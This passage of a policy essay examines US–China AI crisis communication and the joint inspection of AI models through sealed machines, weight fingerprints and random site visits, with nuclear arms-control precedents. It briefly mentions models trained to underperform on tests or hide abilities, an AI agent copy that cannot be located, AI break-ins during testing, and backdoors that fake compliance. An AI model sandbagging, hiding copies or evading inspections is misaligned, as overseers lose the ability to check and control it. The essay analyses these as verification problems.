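Published proposals contain little about testing the line. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep it working. Ruhl proposes that the two governments notify each other of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as nuclear powers announce missile launches. These notices would keep the line in regular use, but they would also reveal each side's progress in the AI race, so they are probably the least acceptable form of routine use. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, has suggested that American and Chinese defence officials run joint crisis simulations, though not specifically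 about AI.

Test messages could be much more modest. An automatic signal every hour would show that the equipment worked, much as the operators' hourly test messages did on the Washington–Moscow hotline. Once a month, one side could send the other a fictional notice at an unexpected hour. Staff would record how long a technical officer took to read it and to reach an engineer at the right company, and how long a useful answer took to come back. On the first of these measures, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have taken almost 36 hours.

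The fictional cases should be ambiguous, because officials will rarely face clear ones. One might describe a Chinese shopping agent that has appeared in the billing system of an American power company. The developer thinks the agent has stopped but cannot find one of its copies. The American team would have to decide what to ask, whether to cut the connection and whom to wake, while the Chinese team decided how much it could say about the agent. Each test would need a code, agreed beforehand, marking it as an exercise so that nobody acted on an invented attack.

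Each side would learn something from joint simulations about how the other behaves under pressure, which is a reason to begin with timing tests and leave the simulations until later. Washington and Beijing could also each measure this month, without the other's agreement, how long it takes to reach an AI company's security team at three in the morning.

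## Joint inspection of AI models without handing over the models

A government that receives an incident alert has to take the sender's word for most of it. Joint inspection would let each side check the other's models, ideally before an accident. The United States and China have not agreed to anything like this. The closest they have come is a plan to discuss how to assess advanced models before release. Scott Bessent described the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

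An inspector with enough access to check a model may also have enough to steal it, either by copying the weights or by training a cheaper model on its answers. Even just by walking through the data centre, an inspector could learn how the developer connects its chips and organises its training, which could help a rival build a similar model.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades.

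### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had still not ratified it, because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX, which used a cable buried close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing showed the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred to measure tremors from far away, which did not require foreigners at their test site.

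In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. They set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988) and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. Both teams took their own equipment to both explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. A test site manager told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada test cost $25 million and served only to demonstrate the instruments (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). The Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk to bore the hole exactly as they wanted.

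After the second explosion, the White House declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House was not a neutral judge because it already preferred CORRTEX, but the two governments settled their differences over measurement, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

Both sides wanted to know only the size of the explosion, which they could measure from outside the bomb. They also tested the instruments before relying on them. American and Chinese specialists could likewise practise an inspection on a model whose weights are already public. Any mistake would then reveal a flaw in the method without exposing anyone's secrets.

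The experiment provides much less evidence about cooperation when relations are hostile. It took place during the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, and the participants remembered it mainly for the friendships. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

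### Instruments that show only yes or no

Confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead is harder than measuring an explosion, because the radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the secret measurement inside a closed box and displays only an answer both sides have agreed on, such as a green or red light.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built an early warhead-inspection device, called CIVET, in the 1990s. Vanier, Sviridov and Seldiakov explain that it had a single, specially designed circuit board that could do very little, so that outsiders could check it easily. A team of Russian experts later studied the design. Its simplicity addressed both the warhead owner's fear that the device would leak secrets and the inspector's fear that the owner had rigged it to give a passing result every time.

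A different approach is to never record the secret. Suppose a detector collects 1,000 bubbles when researchers fire neutrons straight at it, but only 400 when a genuine warhead stands in the way. The owner secretly puts 600 bubbles in the detector beforehand. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 1,000, the same as an empty detector would collect with nothing in the way, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the count. A fake that lets through enough neutrons to make 450 bubbles brings the total to 1,050 and fails. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on a trusted warhead and which on the one under test, so the owner can't adjust the hidden number to suit a fake. Princeton University (2016) reported that this worked in a laboratory, with patterns of cubes in place of warheads.

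Rivals have barely used such devices on real weapons. New START inspectors carried neutron detectors mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The United States and Britain have tested verification methods on actual warheads, but a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets, so an instrument that leaked secrets would have done no harm, as the U.S. Department of Energy (2017) points out. Allies could likewise test AI inspection equipment to find leaks before rivals use it.

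### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspectors could catch almost any cheating on weapons limits if the host let them go everywhere. Hosts refuse because inspectors would also see things that could help a rival defeat them in a war or an arms race. Governments often give a different reason for not limiting weapons, which is that the other side would cheat.

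In this model, the chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating, but inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterrence needs a detection chance of at least 0.6 but the host can safely allow only enough access for 0.5, no deal is possible. If a better instrument reveals less and raises the safe level to 0.7, the two sides can agree on any detection chance from 0.6 to 0.7.

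In their most striking case, Iraq, UN inspectors looked for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War while the United States was trying to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The Iraqi office that concealed weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed his personal security. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to that office and to his palaces. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

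A state may also refuse inspectors because it is weaker than others think. Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which spies could easily count, but resisted inspections of its other forces. The First Lord of the Admiralty feared exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer might refuse inspectors for the same reason if its best model or its security was worse than its rivals believed.

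Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem. For a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. The sensor helped make the agreement possible, but so did the Soviet leaders' conclusion that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting the country. The theory is a weaker guide to AI because nobody can measure in advance how much exposure a government will tolerate, and the government may change its mind.

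AI makes the trade-off harder because the same data centre can serve commerce, research and intelligence work. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better analysis improves both inspection and espionage. A series of routine reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring records, could reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments. A government that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less certain and demand more access, which will increase the first government's fear. Daley wants inspections that use technical means to separate the agreed answer from all other information, but he considers it unproven that this can be done against a hostile state.

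### An AI inspection, step by step

Suppose Chinese inspectors want to know whether an American model would help someone break into a power grid.

The developer first commits to a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. Because the developer hands over the hash before it sees the tests, it cannot swap in a safer model afterwards. The hash should also cover the surrounding software and standing instructions, since the same weights can behave very differently with other tools. A Microsoft service already specifies approved versions of the model, its software and its instructions in this way, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without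 Exposing the Model* (2026).

The developer then loads the model on a sealed machine that both sides have examined. The usual technology is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a calculation even from the machine's owner. The processor also signs a statement identifying the software it is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that support on AI chips, most mature in Nvidia's version, has made this practical, but that users still have to trust the companies that make the hardware and run the cloud.

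Rivals would find that trust hard to give, since China and the United States each have little reason to rely on the other's chips. Inspectors could buy two identical machines, pick one at random for the test and take the other apart. But an advanced AI chip has more than 200 billion transistors, and CIVET's designers thought an inspector should not have to check much more than one simple circuit board. If the test runs at the developer's own site, the weights never leave it, but the developer has plenty of time to tamper with the machine.

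One possible way around the problem is to avoid relying on the processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the data entering and leaving a group of AI computers, so that both sides can check it later. The design is schematic, and nobody has yet shown it working between rivals.

Next the inspectors run the agreed tests. They want to keep the questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass, but the developer will want to read any foreign program before running it on a machine that holds the weights. A reasonable compromise would be to let both sides read the program that gives and grades the test, while the questions stay encrypted until they are inside the machine. Even then, the results may understate what the model can do, either because the developer trained it to underperform or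 because a fixed list of questions reveals less than a determined attacker would.

The machine releases only the agreed results. A thousand pass-or-fail results carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion. Inspectors therefore could not copy the model from these results. Releasing the model's full answers could easily do harm, because a rival could use them for training. Even a single pass or fail can reveal a valuable secret. If a US model passed a test of its ability to break into power grids, Beijing would learn something that Washington might have preferred to hide.

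Finally, the inspectors check that the model they tested is the one in use. If the public service also runs on sealed machines, each answer can come with a signature that includes the model's fingerprint. Other methods are slower or less certain. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer can take hundreds of seconds per question, and proposes checking a sample of the model's internal calculations instead. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how an auditor could confirm later changes to a model by repeating blocks of training inside a sealed machine and comparing the results with recorded hashes.

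None of these methods helps with a model that inspectors do not know about. Both break-ins by OpenAI models in 2026 happened during internal research or testing, so a check on the company's public service would have missed the models responsible.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that covers most of this sequence (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The developer and the auditor each send encrypted material to a sealed machine. The machine runs the tests and publishes one overall score, signed together with the fingerprints of the model and the tests. Users can then confirm that their answers come from the model that received that score.

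The prototype used a compressed version of a small published model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It ran three standard benchmarks with 500 questions each. The sealed machine produced fewer than 2 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model got 51 percent right, compared with 59 percent for the full version on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version built for suitable AI chips could cut the extra cost to about five times the normal cost.

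They also had to trust Amazon, which made the sealed hardware. Running the audit on several makers' machines would let each rival believe the result from the machine it trusted, but it would also give spies more machines to attack, and a flaw in any one of them could leak the weights.

| Step | Demonstrated by late 2026 | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint the weights | Routine for any file | That the developer has submitted its real model |
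| Load them on a sealed machine | Commercial services; an audit of a small model | A machine that two hostile governments both trust |
| Run agreed tests | Standard benchmarks on a small model | Reliable tests of a model trained to hide its abilities |
| Release only agreed results | A single signed score | Protection against a state that combines many results with its own spying |
| Match the tested model to the one in use | Signed answers from a small sealed service; research on spot checks | Coverage of internal and military use |

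Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study these gaps together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, describes three complementary approaches, based on human oversight, mathematical proof and computing infrastructure. It finds that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. Some developers want such tools too. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing the development of automated AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

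### How many sites to visit

Inspectors could not be everywhere, so they would probably visit a random sample of data centres. Suppose a country declares 20 sites and has lied about 2 of them, which run models that nobody has tested. Inspectors visit 5. The chance that they miss both false sites is

(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55

They therefore find at least one with probability 0.45. If they draw a fresh sample in each of four independent rounds, the chance of missing both every time is 0.55⁴, or about 0.09, so the chance of finding at least one rises to about 0.91.

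This assumes that inspectors always recognise a false site and that its owner cannot clean it up before they arrive. If they recognise one only 70 percent of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.32 for one round and 0.79 for four. With a round every three months, four rounds also take most of a year, and by then the developer may have finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

Governments also have to decide how much doubt to accept, and they can't calculate the answer with a formula. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments. In the example above, three visits would find a false site with probability 0.28 and seven with probability 0.59, and a sceptic could call either inadequate. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the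 treaty.

This method cannot detect undeclared sites. If a country follows the rules at the 20 declared sites but has 2 secret ones, inspectors can visit all 20 and find nothing. A government that planned to cheat would naturally use secret sites. To find them, the other side would need to track chips from the factory, watch for unexplained electricity use or rely on spies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make chip tracking a central part of a proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. Such tracking would also need help from other countries, since Chinese companies have trained models on chips rented abroad.

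### Which research rivals could share

The two countries could study inspection methods together long before either admits an inspector. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical AI safety on each of the four risks of working with a rival.

| Area | Makes AI more capable in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
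| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification methods suit cooperation between rivals because they mostly confirm claims, such as how much computing a training run used. This seldom improves a model, and the parties can limit themselves to properties they all know about. The main dangers are that researchers may have to discuss sensitive hardware, and that one side may plant a backdoor that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

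Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for guarding model weights. They are the best of the options because they record what both sides already know, and neither side has to touch the other's systems. Their weakness is political, since governments and companies could use them to favour their own industries, as they have with other international standards.

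Infrastructure means shared tools and computers for safety research. Software for running tests is fairly harmless, but a shared computing cluster could also be used to train dangerous models, and building it might reveal details of existing national systems.

Evaluations, which test models for abilities and dangers, are more delicate. Testers use techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own models. One such technique, asking a model to "think step by step", began as a simple prompt and later went into some products. Tests for biological or cyber dangers can also contain secrets. Sharing tests for false or biased answers carries much less risk.

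These ratings are expert judgments and do not account for how useful each kind of cooperation would be. Bucknall and colleagues do not tell rivals to avoid the two riskier areas. Their rating for verification covers only research, not actual inspections.

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers.

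### The fear of passing on technology

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that Americans would benefit from safer Chinese AI, but warns that many safety techniques also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train another model to do so. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips.

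Safer technology may also encourage people to take more risks with it. The United States declined to share nuclear locks with Pakistan partly because it feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. China might similarly put AI into more of its weapons if it could control the AI better. RAND would therefore avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. It notes that Americans could learn from China in these areas, since China's AI regulations already required some incident reporting.

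One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues more narrowly that leading companies in both countries probably already know most of the general technical figures that American companies might publish. This argument is persuasive for those figures, but it does not extend to a new test for biological weapons.

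The Carnegie Endowment (2026) answers that governments can choose what to share. It recommends limited exchanges about new threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, with less sensitive subjects left to unofficial meetings. It disagrees with RAND about sharing approaches to testing, which it considers among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange.

The objection applies more strongly to exchanging testing methods than to sealed inspection, because a sealed machine can keep the test questions from the developer and the model from the inspector. But American engineers who helped secure the machine would also be teaching Chinese companies how to protect their model weights from American spies, and Chinese engineers would be teaching American companies how to protect theirs from Chinese spies. Neither country's intelligence services would welcome this.

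### Inspections in a crisis

Joint inspections would probably be among the first things to stop in a serious crisis. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state open to inspectors is easier to attack, so it has reason to shut them out before fighting starts. A map of a country's data centres, with their power supplies and security, would help inspectors check compliance but could also help an attacker choose targets. During its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American nuclear inspectors while still keeping to New START's limits.

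Shutting out inspectors could make the crisis worse. The other side would have to guess whether its rival was protecting itself or preparing something, and the Americans guessed wrong about Iraq's weapons after years of inspections. The danger is greater if the two governments have come to depend on the visits. It might be better for the agreement to let either side pause visits for a fixed period, say 30 days, without giving a reason. A pause would then be less alarming, and visits would resume on a known date without new negotiations, although a government could still refuse to let the inspectors back in.

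Sealed machines could keep reporting after the inspectors left. This would help for a while, but the host could unplug them, and the other side would trust their reports less the longer they were left unattended. Sanctions might also disable them by accident. The machines' signatures depend on the manufacturer, so the checks could fail if Washington barred an American chipmaker from supporting equipment in China.

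The last results would remain on record, with the fingerprints of the models that passed. These records would lose their value much faster than an old count of missile silos, because a developer can replace an AI model in an afternoon.
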